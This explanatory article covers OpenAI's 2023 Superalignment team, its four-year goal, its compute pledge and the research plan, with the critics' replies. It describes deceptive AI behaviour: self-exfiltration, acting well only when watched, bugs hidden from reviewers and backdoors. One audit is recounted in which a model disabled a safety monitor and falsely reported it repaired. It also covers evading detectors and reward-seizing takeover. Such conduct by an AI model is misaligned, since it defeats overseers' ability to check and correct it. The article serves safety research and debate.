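# OpenAI's Superalignment announcement of July 2023 and its four-year goal

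## What did OpenAI announce on 5 July 2023?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new research team called Superalignment in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans, and aligning it means getting it to follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and would lead the team together. OpenAI also pledged the effort a fifth of the compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) that it had secured by that date.

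### The claims

Sutskever and Leike began by writing that superintelligence would have more impact than any earlier invention and could help solve many of the world's most important problems. They warned that it could also lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", but gave no probability for this and didn't describe how it might happen. Leike was more specific in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. He worried most about systematic lying by AI systems and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere its developers can't reach.

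Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". In footnote A, they admitted to a lot of uncertainty over how fast the technology would develop in the next few years. The same footnote explains why they wrote about superintelligence rather than the more familiar AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. The Center for AI Safety explained to lay readers of its newsletter that month that AGI is about breadth of performance. Sutskever and Leike wanted a word for a much higher level of capability, and because they couldn't tell how quickly AI would get there, they chose to aim at the harder target. They apparently reasoned that if progress was fast, a method that worked only for human-level systems could be out of date soon after it arrived.

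OpenAI wrote that managing the danger would require new institutions for governance and an answer to a technical question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The team took on only the technical question. In the announcement's most quoted admission, OpenAI, whose business was building more capable AI, said it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, or for preventing it from "going rogue".

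The main method that had already worked on ChatGPT was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters judge to be better. A rater sees several answers to the same request and picks the one they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, and the first model then learns to produce answers that score well on those predictions. RLHF worked remarkably well for the resources it required. OpenAI reported in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, over one a hundred times larger that was not. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the compute used for the original training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time.

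Two weeks after the announcement, Leike explained the problem with relying on human raters to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. RLHF relies on a person being able to tell which of two answers is better. For ChatGPT this mostly held, because its tasks weren't that complex. But when a model writes an entire large codebase, no rater will find every bug, so the rater ends up rewarding code that looks right, and the model isn't penalized for flaws that nobody spots. Leike said that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes that humans would find, when the goal is for it to avoid mistakes in general. The difference matters little while raters catch nearly everything, but it grows as the model overtakes the rater, and making the model smarter doesn't make the rater better at finding mistakes.

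This argument is based on how the method works, since nobody in 2023 had a system much smarter than its raters to test it on. Sutskever and Leike still wrote without qualification that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", and Leike told Filan that many people in the field shared this belief.

Footnote B lists two further assumptions that might fail. The first is that models will keep generalizing well in use, meaning that they will behave sensibly on tasks unlike the ones in their training. Leike told Filan that InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages, although nearly all of its RLHF examples were in English. But ChatGPT, which had learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, helped anyway when a user asked it to play a role. Leike said he didn't know why instruction-following carried over and refusal didn't, and doubted that anyone did. The second assumption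 is that models can't detect and undermine supervision during training. A model that could do this might behave well only while somebody was checking, so its good record would be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

Their proposed way out, in a sentence, was to align a roughly human-level AI system first and have it do the alignment research.

OpenAI promised to share the results broadly and considered work on the alignment and safety of other companies' models an important part of its job. But Leike told Wiblin that the team wasn't focusing on publications as such, and would write something up when it had found something interesting.

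They also set the team apart from OpenAI's work on its products. Other staff would go on making ChatGPT safer and dealing with misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance, while Superalignment would study problems that didn't exist yet. For example, Leike told Wiblin that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, couldn't hide a Trojan (malicious code in disguise) in a program well enough to keep its user from spotting it, but a future model might. Leike still wanted the team's methods to help align GPT-5, the next model in the series, because otherwise the researchers would have no feedback on whether those methods were any good. He described the task to Filan as aligning one AI system to one set of human values, and he treated the question of which values, and who gets to choose them, as separate.

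### OpenAI's earlier statements

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had already set out most of this in August 2022, in OpenAI's statement on alignment research. They didn't expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, and they warned that models might learn to tell raters what the raters wanted to hear. They wanted to build an AI system that could make faster and better progress on alignment research than people can. They conceded that OpenAI was underinvesting in robustness and in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). They also committed to sharing their research, but only "when it's safe to do so", a condition that Sutskever and Leike left out in 2023.

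In 2022, OpenAI researchers thought the company could probably get useful AI alignment researchers "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". A year later, Sutskever and Leike wrote that aligning a superintelligence would require scientific and technical breakthroughs. The two statements are compatible, since the first is only about a research assistant, but someone who had read only the first would have thought the problem more routine.

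Two OpenAI posts from the first half of 2023 also led up to the announcement. In February the chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), restated the company's mission in *Planning for AGI and beyond*: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a higher bar than the usual one. In a passage that Filan later read out to Leike, the company warned that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and argued that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. In May Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another cofounder, published "Governance of superintelligence", about how governments and companies should prepare. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

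The July announcement was the technical counterpart to that post, and Sutskever co-wrote both. It added a deadline and a budget to the 2022 plan.

### The team

Leike had worked on RLHF since its early days. He spent four years on it and related methods at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021. Sutskever was new to full-time alignment work, and the announcement emphasized that he had made superintelligence alignment his core research focus.

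Superalignment was partly a new name for an existing team. Leike told Filan that OpenAI's alignment team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, mainly GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that would appear only in later systems. After ChatGPT became a huge product, the practical work spread across the company, to probably more than a hundred people. The scalable half became Superalignment, and most of the old alignment team joined it, along with researchers from elsewhere in OpenAI. Leike said the name was meant to stress the focus on superintelligence, not to slight the other work.

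The team had about 20 people in July 2023. Leike thought it might reach 30 by the end of the year and doubted it would pass 100 within the four years. He expected the real growth to come from AI systems doing the research, in numbers equivalent to millions of employees.

At the end of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, Sutskever and Leike invited applications for research engineer, research scientist and research manager posts. They addressed the invitation to people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment. Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI didn't distinguish sharply between engineers and scientists, since both would write code and run experiments, though scientists would think harder about which experiments to run. Applicants didn't need a PhD, he said, and someone from another technical field who had taken six months off to reimplement machine learning papers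 would be a plausible candidate. He expected to hire at least ten people by the end of the year, most of them new to alignment, partly because so few people already worked on it. He thought newcomers could learn what they needed to know about alignment on the job.

OpenAI based its hiring call on the claim that superintelligence alignment "is fundamentally a machine learning problem", which Leike repeated on Twitter. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, arguing that alignment was a complex multidisciplinary problem that people would work on largely by means of machine learning, and that a shortage of other skills also held it back. A commenter under that essay spoke for the team and defended "my original statement", so this was evidently Leike. He conceded that the statement was "too strong" and said he regretted it, but still held that some of the core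 difficulties are machine learning problems. That narrower claim is enough to justify recruiting machine learning experts, but it gives no reason to think they would be sufficient.

### The compute pledge

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and nearly every part of that wording needs careful reading.

"Secured to date" fixes the amount as of July 2023, so the pledge would not grow with later orders. Leike told both interviewers that it covered all the compute OpenAI then had access to plus everything it had ordered, which makes the base larger than the machines running that summer. People soon dropped the qualification. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and Wiblin told his listeners that OpenAI would devote 20% of its computational resources.

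Because OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, the pledged amount would become a smaller share of its total compute as that total grew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and so pledged 20. If its total tripled every year, it would have 900 units after two years, and the pledged 20 would be about 2% of them. After four years the total would be 8,100 units and the pledged share about 0.25%. If the total only doubled each year, the share after four years would be 1.25%.

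One of Wiblin's listeners raised more or less this objection, asking whether OpenAI might be increasing its spending on capabilities much faster than its spending on alignment. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with other investments in alignment, and by that measure it was well over three times what OpenAI had been doing. In a Twitter thread that thezvi quotes, he called it the largest investment in alignment ever made and "probably more than humanity has spent on alignment research in total so far", without giving a figure. The pledge could be enormous for such a small field and still be very little compared with what OpenAI spends on making its models more capable.

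Filan asked why the figure was 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike said that OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious. If the number had been much larger, people could reasonably have doubted that the company would keep to it, because OpenAI still planned to train state-of-the-art models, which need a lot of compute. Leike's team asked for compute because its strategy was to turn compute into alignment. Once an AI system can do alignment research, more compute produces more research, so the strategy made sense only if the team was assured of having that compute.

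"Over the next four years" is harder to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI would use a fifth of the machines for the problem throughout that period, or that it would set aside a fixed amount of computing time for researchers to use at any point before mid-2027. Leike's remarks to Filan fit the second reading somewhat better. He said the team still had to work out how to use the compute wisely, and that it might need much less than the full amount, or might need more and have to ask for it.

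The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. Its first paragraph gives the compute to "this effort", which most readers took to mean the new team. Further down, Sutskever and Leike dedicate it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", call the team OpenAI's chief basic research bet, and add that they expect many other teams to contribute. Leike confirmed the broader reading when Wiblin suggested that the team must have an extraordinary amount of compute per person. He replied that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". Superalignment might develop a method, and another group that was good at scaling might then use most of the allocation to run it. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got the 20%. Under the announcement's wording, however, OpenAI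 could still count compute that other teams had used on the same problem.

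## How was AI meant to help align superintelligence?

Sutskever and Leike intended to have AI work out how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI gave their team the smaller job of building a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher" that people could trust, then running it on vast amounts of compute. Leike told Filan that the plan was "somewhat crazy", since it uses AI to solve a problem that building AI creates, but he thought it was the best one available and likely to succeed.

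### The automated alignment researcher

Leike told Filan that he expected AI to take over one type of task after another, rather than replace the team one person at a time, while people concentrated on whatever was left. Much alignment work is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing experiments, running them and looking at the results, and he expected the field to automate that anyway. His team would try to automate the work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments might improve oversight or what to do next after finishing a paper. Other people would work on making the underlying model smart enough.

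"Human-level" is a loose label here. GPT-4 already knew more facts than any person, and it was worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. Leike cared more about whether a model could be useful for research without also being good at lying consistently or at copying its own weights out of the company, and he wanted to measure both. (thezvi thought that any system this good at research would already be an AGI, so that the danger would arrive with the first step.)

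Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, and he spoke of 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and the tasks they hand to AI no longer take any human time. If AI does 90% of the work, people spend 10 hours on each project, so the same staff can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. At 99% they can finish 100, and at 99.9%, 1,000. In general, automating a share *p* of the work multiplies output by 1/(1 − *p*).

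This assumes that human time is the only bottleneck, although experiments also need compute and take time to run. It also assumes that nobody checks what the AI produces. If checking a piece of work takes 5% of the time a person would have needed to do it, automating 99% of a 100-hour project leaves one hour of human work and about five hours of checking. Output then rises about 17-fold instead of 100-fold, and further automation can't bring the total gain above 20-fold. How much the plan helps therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can judge research they didn't do.

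Leike wanted to give the system small, self-contained tasks and piece the results together, so that it would never need long-term goals of its own. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without thinking about the whole project. Leike replied that the prompt could include the broader goal. Training would reward the system for suggestions that looked good to a person at the time, so nobody would have to wait years to see how the project turned out. He accepted that this might make the system less capable, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. He thought OpenAI could tolerate a high tax because a system used in-house for research only has to be more useful than hiring more people, whereas a safer but much less capable chatbot would lose its customers.

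Leike wanted the first automated researcher to work out how to align the next version of itself, rather than start with superintelligence. That next version could then apply more intelligence to aligning the one after it. He said he didn't know what the eventual solution would be, but he expected it to look very different from current methods, perhaps with formal proofs about how a system behaves. thezvi compared the process to a game of telephone, in which flaws would probably carry over from each system to the next, and said that a weaker system would have to align a stronger one at every stage.

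The plan therefore depends heavily on aligning the first system. To do this, OpenAI proposed to develop a training method that scales, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole pipeline. The five research areas in the announcement fit under these three steps.

### Training: scalable oversight and generalization

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge AI outputs that they would struggle to judge unaided. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Leike guessed that it would account for much of the alignment work.

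In the simplest version, one model writes code and a second, the critique model, points out a possible bug. The human rater only has to confirm that the bug is real, which is much easier than finding it. Recursive reward modelling repeats this. A person and an AI assistant together supervise a new system on a task too hard for the person alone, and that system can then help supervise a still harder task. This works only if helping to evaluate a task is easier than doing it, because otherwise training the assistant is as hard as the original problem.

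OpenAI had some evidence for the first step, using AI to help people evaluate outputs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticize short summaries of a passage. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When summaries were written to be deliberately misleading, assisted readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted readers. The share of valid criticisms stayed about the same, so readers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. But people can judge short summaries without help, and the experiment couldn't show that critiques would still work on tasks people can't judge alone.

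Filan worried that a critic trained on human approval might learn to write criticisms that merely sound good, which would bring back the original problem with RLHF. Leike called this a valid concern and wanted to measure it. One method is to plant a subtle flaw in a good answer and see how often people find it, with and without AI help. Researchers can also use the planted flaws to measure what he called the discriminator–critique gap.

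In a hypothetical example, researchers plant one bug in each of 100 programs. They train one copy of a model, the discriminator, to tell flawed programs from clean ones, and it catches 90 of the flawed ones. They then ask the model to write critiques of the same programs, and the critiques mention only 60 of the bugs, a gap of 30 percentage points. Assuming the discriminator caught everything the critiques mention, a reviewer who relies on the critiques will miss 40 bugs: 10 that the model can't detect and 30 that it can detect but doesn't report. The 30 are more worrying because another copy of the model could predict that the reviewer would miss bugs of that kind, and plant them. If the gap were close to zero, the reviewer could be more confident that the model reports what it detects.

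This assumes that training a discriminator brings out what the model knows. Leike thought it would, since training can adjust every weight in the network. He reasoned that if one neuron in a million held the answer, the number of examples needed to find it would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which for a million is about 20 in base 2. A gap can also have an innocent cause. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a discriminator might mark an answer down because its style suggests a careless writer, without detecting the specific error.

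They also measured the gap, though slightly differently, by comparing how much an answer improves when the discriminator picks the better of two with how much it improves when the choice is based on critiques. The discriminator did better on summaries and a logic puzzle, and worse on addition and a reading test. On summaries, the gap stayed about constant as models got larger. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay from before the announcement, Leike called the gap surprisingly small but was worried that it didn't shrink.

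AI systems now check one another's work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes a 2026 experiment in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop safety training methods, while another AI model read the code for each method and blocked shortcuts. But the agents worked only on failures that benchmarks can score, and the paper classes scalable oversight itself among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Monitors also have known blind spots, and in May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company, published a benchmark of transcripts that exploit them.

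Generalization, the other half of the training step, concerns the work that nobody checks. Leike originally planned to avoid relying on it by having people check a random sample of a model's work, so that the unchecked tasks resembled the checked ones. Sutskever kept asking whether the team could instead learn to predict and control how a model behaves on tasks unlike those it was supervised on, and a group led by Collin Burns took up the question. They split existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model gets right, and hard ones, then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. If this worked well enough, OpenAI could train a reward model only on tasks that people can judge with confidence and then use it on tasks that they can't.

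Leike also wanted to train one model through scalable oversight and another through generalization, and have each check the other's answers.

More recent evidence is about easier kinds of transfer. Chen and colleagues found that methods their agents had tuned on small models also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a model supervised only on easy work will behave well on work too hard for people to judge.

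### Validation: searching for bad behaviour and bad internals

A model can get good training results whether it wants to help or is only pretending to. Leike told Filan that the team therefore needed separate validation methods, and that models shouldn't be "directly selected on passing the validation tests".

Suppose a tool looks inside a model and raises an alarm when it finds signs of planned deception. If developers train the model until the alarm stops, the model may have given up deception, or it may have learned a form of deception that the tool doesn't detect. The alarm is silent in both cases, so developers can no longer use it to tell them apart. thezvi made a similar objection to the Superalignment plan, arguing that the more precisely developers respond to each problem they detect, the more they teach the system to get around their detectors. Keeping the tests out of the training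 data doesn't fully solve this, because a developer who keeps retraining until some version passes is still selecting for models that pass.

OpenAI's "robustness" research was an automated search for situations where a model does something it shouldn't. Such searches are now a normal part of testing at Anthropic. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. The agent also found odd behaviour that Anthropic described in its report on Claude 4.

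Automated interpretability looks for problems inside the model. Leike wanted a method that could examine single neurons, so as not to miss details, and still cover an entire network, which no human team could do by hand. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 how strongly a neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, responded to various pieces of text. GPT-4 then proposed a plain English explanation of the neuron's responses, and a language model scored how well the explanation fitted them. The researchers repeated this for every neuron in GPT-2.

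Leike admitted that most of the explanations weren't very good. Networks spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, so a single neuron is probably the wrong thing to explain. An explanation can also seem to fit a neuron and still be wrong. The researchers found a neuron that responded to text about Canada, but to be sure of what it did, someone would have to write new passages, some about Canada and some merely similar, and check whether the neuron responded differently to the two kinds. Leike thought interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving alignment. He would have been impressed if it had revealed something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4.

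Interpretability still tends to work less well than plain questioning. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and had an AI investigator try to identify the behaviour in each. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Interpretability tools raised success from about 40% to 47% on average on the easier of the document-trained models, but slightly reduced it on the models with the strongest training against confessing. In one case, a tool that breaks a model's activity into readable features helped the investigator catch a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 runs out of 16, up from 1 without the tool. With either of two prompting tools, the investigator caught it in 15.

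### The stress test

In the last research area, adversarial testing, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to check whether these methods could catch a dangerous one. Leike told Filan that the aim was to detect such models, not to repair them. He also wanted to know how hard it is to train a model to deceive people convincingly. If researchers had to give a model many hints before it could deceive them consistently, ordinary models were probably some way from doing it unprompted.

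Leike didn't want to train a model to escape, since it might succeed. He wanted to give it a harmless stand-in goal instead, such as persuading someone to say a catchphrase or, whenever it thinks nobody is looking, running a command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand, which shows that your security is weak without causing you any loss.

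Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind in January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Starting from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. They told a model to do damage, collected its responses, and trained on those responses with the instruction removed. They added two benign models and gave all five to an auditor who didn't know which was which. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. In one, a model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed.

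The human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. The agent alone found only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

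These saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the result is a minimum standard. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. Their AI investigator identified the behaviour in 51% of audits, averaged across tools, when a model had learned it from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. The rate fell to 22% when a model had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. The researchers also describe a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model that exploited flaws in its reward.

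Auditors can often find misalignment that somebody planted. In 2023, thezvi objected that this is the wrong target, because the misalignment to fear is the kind that nobody trained for and that appears in unexpected ways. Sheshadri and colleagues partly agree, saying that behaviours that arise by themselves may be more diffuse than planted ones and harder to find.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

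Recursive reward modelling and handing tasks over to AI both depend on evaluation being easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that evaluation is easier. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

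His most relevant example is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. If checking alignment research took the same small fraction of the time needed to produce it, checking would limit the gain from automation to about 80-fold, which would still be enormous.

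thezvi wasn't convinced. Judging a chess position takes nearly the same skill as playing well, and it is easier to build Twitter, or to grow an apple, than to work out what either does to people. On peer review, he argued that most of those 1,000 hours go into carrying out the work. Painting a house takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, but choosing the colour didn't take 20 hours either. He also called 77% "pretty terrible". Where two committees disagree one of them must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of their decisions were mistakes. And agreement comes cheaply when most papers fail: two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

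Leike himself had listed cases where checking something is harder than producing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to verify one, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognize the dog in the encrypted version. He conceded that flaws planted on purpose may be much harder to find than honest mistakes. A malicious system could put a backdoor into a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. He added that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it might be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

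These exceptions matter even if evaluation is easy 99% of the time, because a deceptive system will put its deception in the other 1%, as thezvi pointed out. Selection also favors misleading research even without any intent to deceive. A commenter on another of Leike's essays, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that picking research because it looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Leike replied that an imperfect measure can still be useful for a while, and that if nobody can recognize good alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because whoever solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. That is a fair point about honest research, but the plan has to work even if the AI is trying to trick its reviewers, which human researchers mostly aren't.

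Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with most of Leike's claims but worried about how people would evaluate AI systems. In comments that thezvi quotes, he contrasted reviewing what a system proposes to do before it acts with letting it act and grading the outcome. Reviewing proposals wastes some of the system's ability, because the system will come to have information about the consequences that its reviewers lack. Grading outcomes avoids this, but the system can then get the highest reward by seizing control of the sensors or of the reward itself, which Christiano feared could lead to an abrupt takeover. He preferred reviewing proposals, and understood Leike to see a larger role for AI systems that run experiments and are judged on the results, much as employees are.

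Leike and Christiano were closer than this suggests. Leike had told Filan about OpenAI's work on mathematics, where rewarding each step of a solution taught a model more than rewarding the final answer. He doubted that the method would always stay competitive, but an automated researcher could use it anyway because it wouldn't have to compete in a market. His main hope was to get AI systems to report every problem they knew of in one another's work, so that a person with a capable assistant could catch malicious code written by an equally capable system. Christiano thought neither danger was large yet. He found it very plausible that AI could produce huge amounts of research before takeover became a significant risk, though he thought developers would eventually need something better. thezvi thought it was "very hard to see" how they could get that much research without substantial takeover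 risk.

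## How did the press and the safety community respond?

Reporters mostly repeated OpenAI's description of the new team. People working on AI safety welcomed the commitment and then argued about the plan, often with Leike.

### The first reports

Reuters covered the announcement the same day. Tong (2023), in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says it is doubling down on preventing AI*, led with the company's plan to invest heavily in keeping AI safe, "eventually using AI to supervise itself". She also interviewed Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, who criticized the plan, saying the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety. She cited a May poll in which 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilization.

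Tong left out the four-year goal and applied the four years only to the compute. She also omitted the words "to date", so the pledge could seem to include compute that OpenAI had yet to buy. Her summary of the research plan used the terms of OpenAI's 2022 statement (human feedback, then AI-assisted evaluation, then AI doing the research) and left out interpretability and the deliberately misaligned models. The South China Morning Post ran the Reuters story as *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, with a headline about the mission using a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

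SiliconANGLE (2023) explained the research plan in more detail but quoted nobody outside OpenAI. It also left out the deadline and described the pledge as 20% of the compute available to OpenAI over the next four years, which is a much bigger promise than OpenAI made. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, a fifth of it after four years would be 81 times the actual pledge.

The Decoder's *Superalignment* got the deadline and the pledge right. It mentioned growing criticism that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current dangers, but didn't name a critic. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* also gave the deadline, and quoted a Twitter exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, asked Leike how he would know if he was failing. But it wrongly said the new team was responsible for the safety of ChatGPT, a job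 OpenAI had left with other staff. None of the four outlets asked what OpenAI would do if the team failed.

Later in July, Liron Shapira, the founder of a company called Relationship Hero, wrote an opinion piece for The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". He explained superalignment as preventing havoc from computers that "can match or outperform humans on any task", which is a lower bar than Sutskever and Leike had in mind. He also reported that one team member called the group the "notkilleveryoneism" team.

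Shapira's first reaction had been much warmer than his opinion piece. On Twitter he called the announcement awesome, said it was more than any competitor was doing, and credited OpenAI with setting a standard that people could later accuse it of missing. But he hadn't really changed his mind by the time of the opinion piece. Even in the Twitter exchange, he agreed that a promise to stop developing more capable AI if alignment stayed unsolved was the "obvious sane thing". The only source for what he and the others wrote on Twitter is an essay on the announcement by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who collected many reactions to it.

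### Was the commitment sincere?

Leike answered questions about the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Some commenters there were delighted by it. One thought it was the frankest official statement about extinction from any company trying to build AGI, and another hoped that DeepMind and Anthropic would try to outdo it. A third had assumed that OpenAI's alignment team had little standing inside the company, and was surprised by the size of the investment.

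thezvi called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" and gave the announcement's introduction an A+. He was also "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, which he thought left the hard parts of the problem as hard as before. He believed that OpenAI had failed to build a culture of safety and that the new team was a chance to start one. He advised people who wanted to work on AI safety to look first at a £100 million British government taskforce, but said he would respect a well-informed decision to join OpenAI.

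Jeffrey Ladish, who also writes about AI risk, wrote on Twitter that committing this much compute was a strong signal that OpenAI meant what it said. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He argued that companies already needed to steer their AI systems better to sell them, so the spending made short-term economic sense and wasn't much evidence of anything else. Ladish accepted that the signal would be weak if the team just worked on RLHF under a new label, but he didn't expect that. Habryka offered to bet that the team's work would look useful to the business almost immediately.

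Leike joined the discussion and said that some of the team's work, such as scalable oversight, would be useful soon, and that the team wouldn't deliberately avoid this. He said most of the work, such as interpretability and generalization, probably wouldn't be useful so soon. Habryka replied that he didn't trust OpenAI enough to take Leike at his word, though he was glad to hear the intention. thezvi thought it would be perverse to avoid useful work on purpose, but he shared the worry that a company will tend to choose research that also helps its products.

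A commitment is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company wouldn't make it. Habryka argued that a purely commercial OpenAI might have funded the same research, and Leike's list of projects with no obvious commercial use is a decent answer to that. But a pledge is much easier to announce than to keep, and according to Fortune's sources, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips it needed. If so, Ladish read too much into the promise, whatever Leike intended.

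Habryka also doubted OpenAI's judgment. He summarized its plan as "let's hope the AI figures it out". He wanted OpenAI to admit that it would be extremely hard to tell whether the team had succeeded, and that AI might become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. He could tolerate a lot of excessive caution, but too much optimism at a company like OpenAI was one of the main ways he expected people to die. Sherjil Ozair defended the optimism. He described Sutskever as someone who believes every problem is solvable and keeps trying approaches until one works, and he thought it was better to try to solve alignment in four years and be wrong than to be right and not try.

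Leike told Wiblin that machine learning researchers outside the safety community were generally excited by the research problems. Those with reservations questioned how fast the technology would develop and whether AI could automate research within a few years. Critics in the safety community mostly assumed that it could, and worried about what would happen then.

### Building AGI first

Leahy wrote on Twitter that he appreciated the commitment but that the plan was to "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, joked that OpenAI's solution to the danger of more capable AI was to build more capable AI faster, though he added that it wasn't a bad approach. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thought an automated alignment researcher was basically an AGI, and asked why OpenAI didn't work on the training, validation and stress-testing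 methods directly.

In a comment under thezvi's essay, Leike replied that his team wasn't trying to teach AI to do machine learning research. He said that would happen without them, and he saw no benefit in speeding it up. Their job was to have alignment methods ready for the first system that could do such research. The confusion is understandable, since the announcement says "Our goal is to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike's comment works as a reply to Belrose because the team would be studying the methods she wanted OpenAI to study.

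It works less well against Leahy, who objected to what OpenAI would do. Leike's own colleagues were among the people building more capable AI. Leike told Wiblin that automated research would come "whether OpenAI does it or not", which may be true, but it doesn't explain why it is safe for OpenAI to help. Leike had made a similar argument in an earlier essay, and thezvi thought it was a reason for deep pessimism.

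Leike answered the charge that using AI to align AI is circular with an analogy to compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Nobody would write a modern compiler entirely in machine instructions, but early programmers could write a very basic one that way and use it to compile a better one. Similarly, he argued, people need to align only a system about as smart as they are, which can then work on the harder problem of aligning smarter ones. If the smartest humans could solve that problem, an equally smart AI should be able to, and if they couldn't, no plan that relies on humans would succeed either. The analogy shows that the plan isn't circular, but it doesn't resolve Leahy's fear that the first human-level AI, unlike a basic compiler, would be dangerous to run.

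Leike told Filan that a related danger was that a system able to do alignment research could also improve its own capabilities. But he argued that training a large new model takes months, so people could use the current one for alignment in the meantime. He also argued that automation that benefited both fields equally would help alignment more, because the alignment community is much smaller than the one working on capabilities.

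The second point depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 10,000 on capabilities. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 1 to 100. If each side instead gets 10,000 AI workers, the ratio becomes about 1 to 2. Leike's argument depends on something like the second case, where the balance is largely set by how much compute a company gives to alignment, so the 20% pledge is more important than it might seem.

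A Twitter user called Simeon was more pessimistic. He thought alignment research needed the highest levels of intelligence while capabilities research clearly didn't, so AI would speed up capabilities research first. This didn't persuade thezvi, who noted that only a few hundred people had ever worked on alignment and saw no strong evidence that a lack of intelligence was holding it back.

### Stopping at human level

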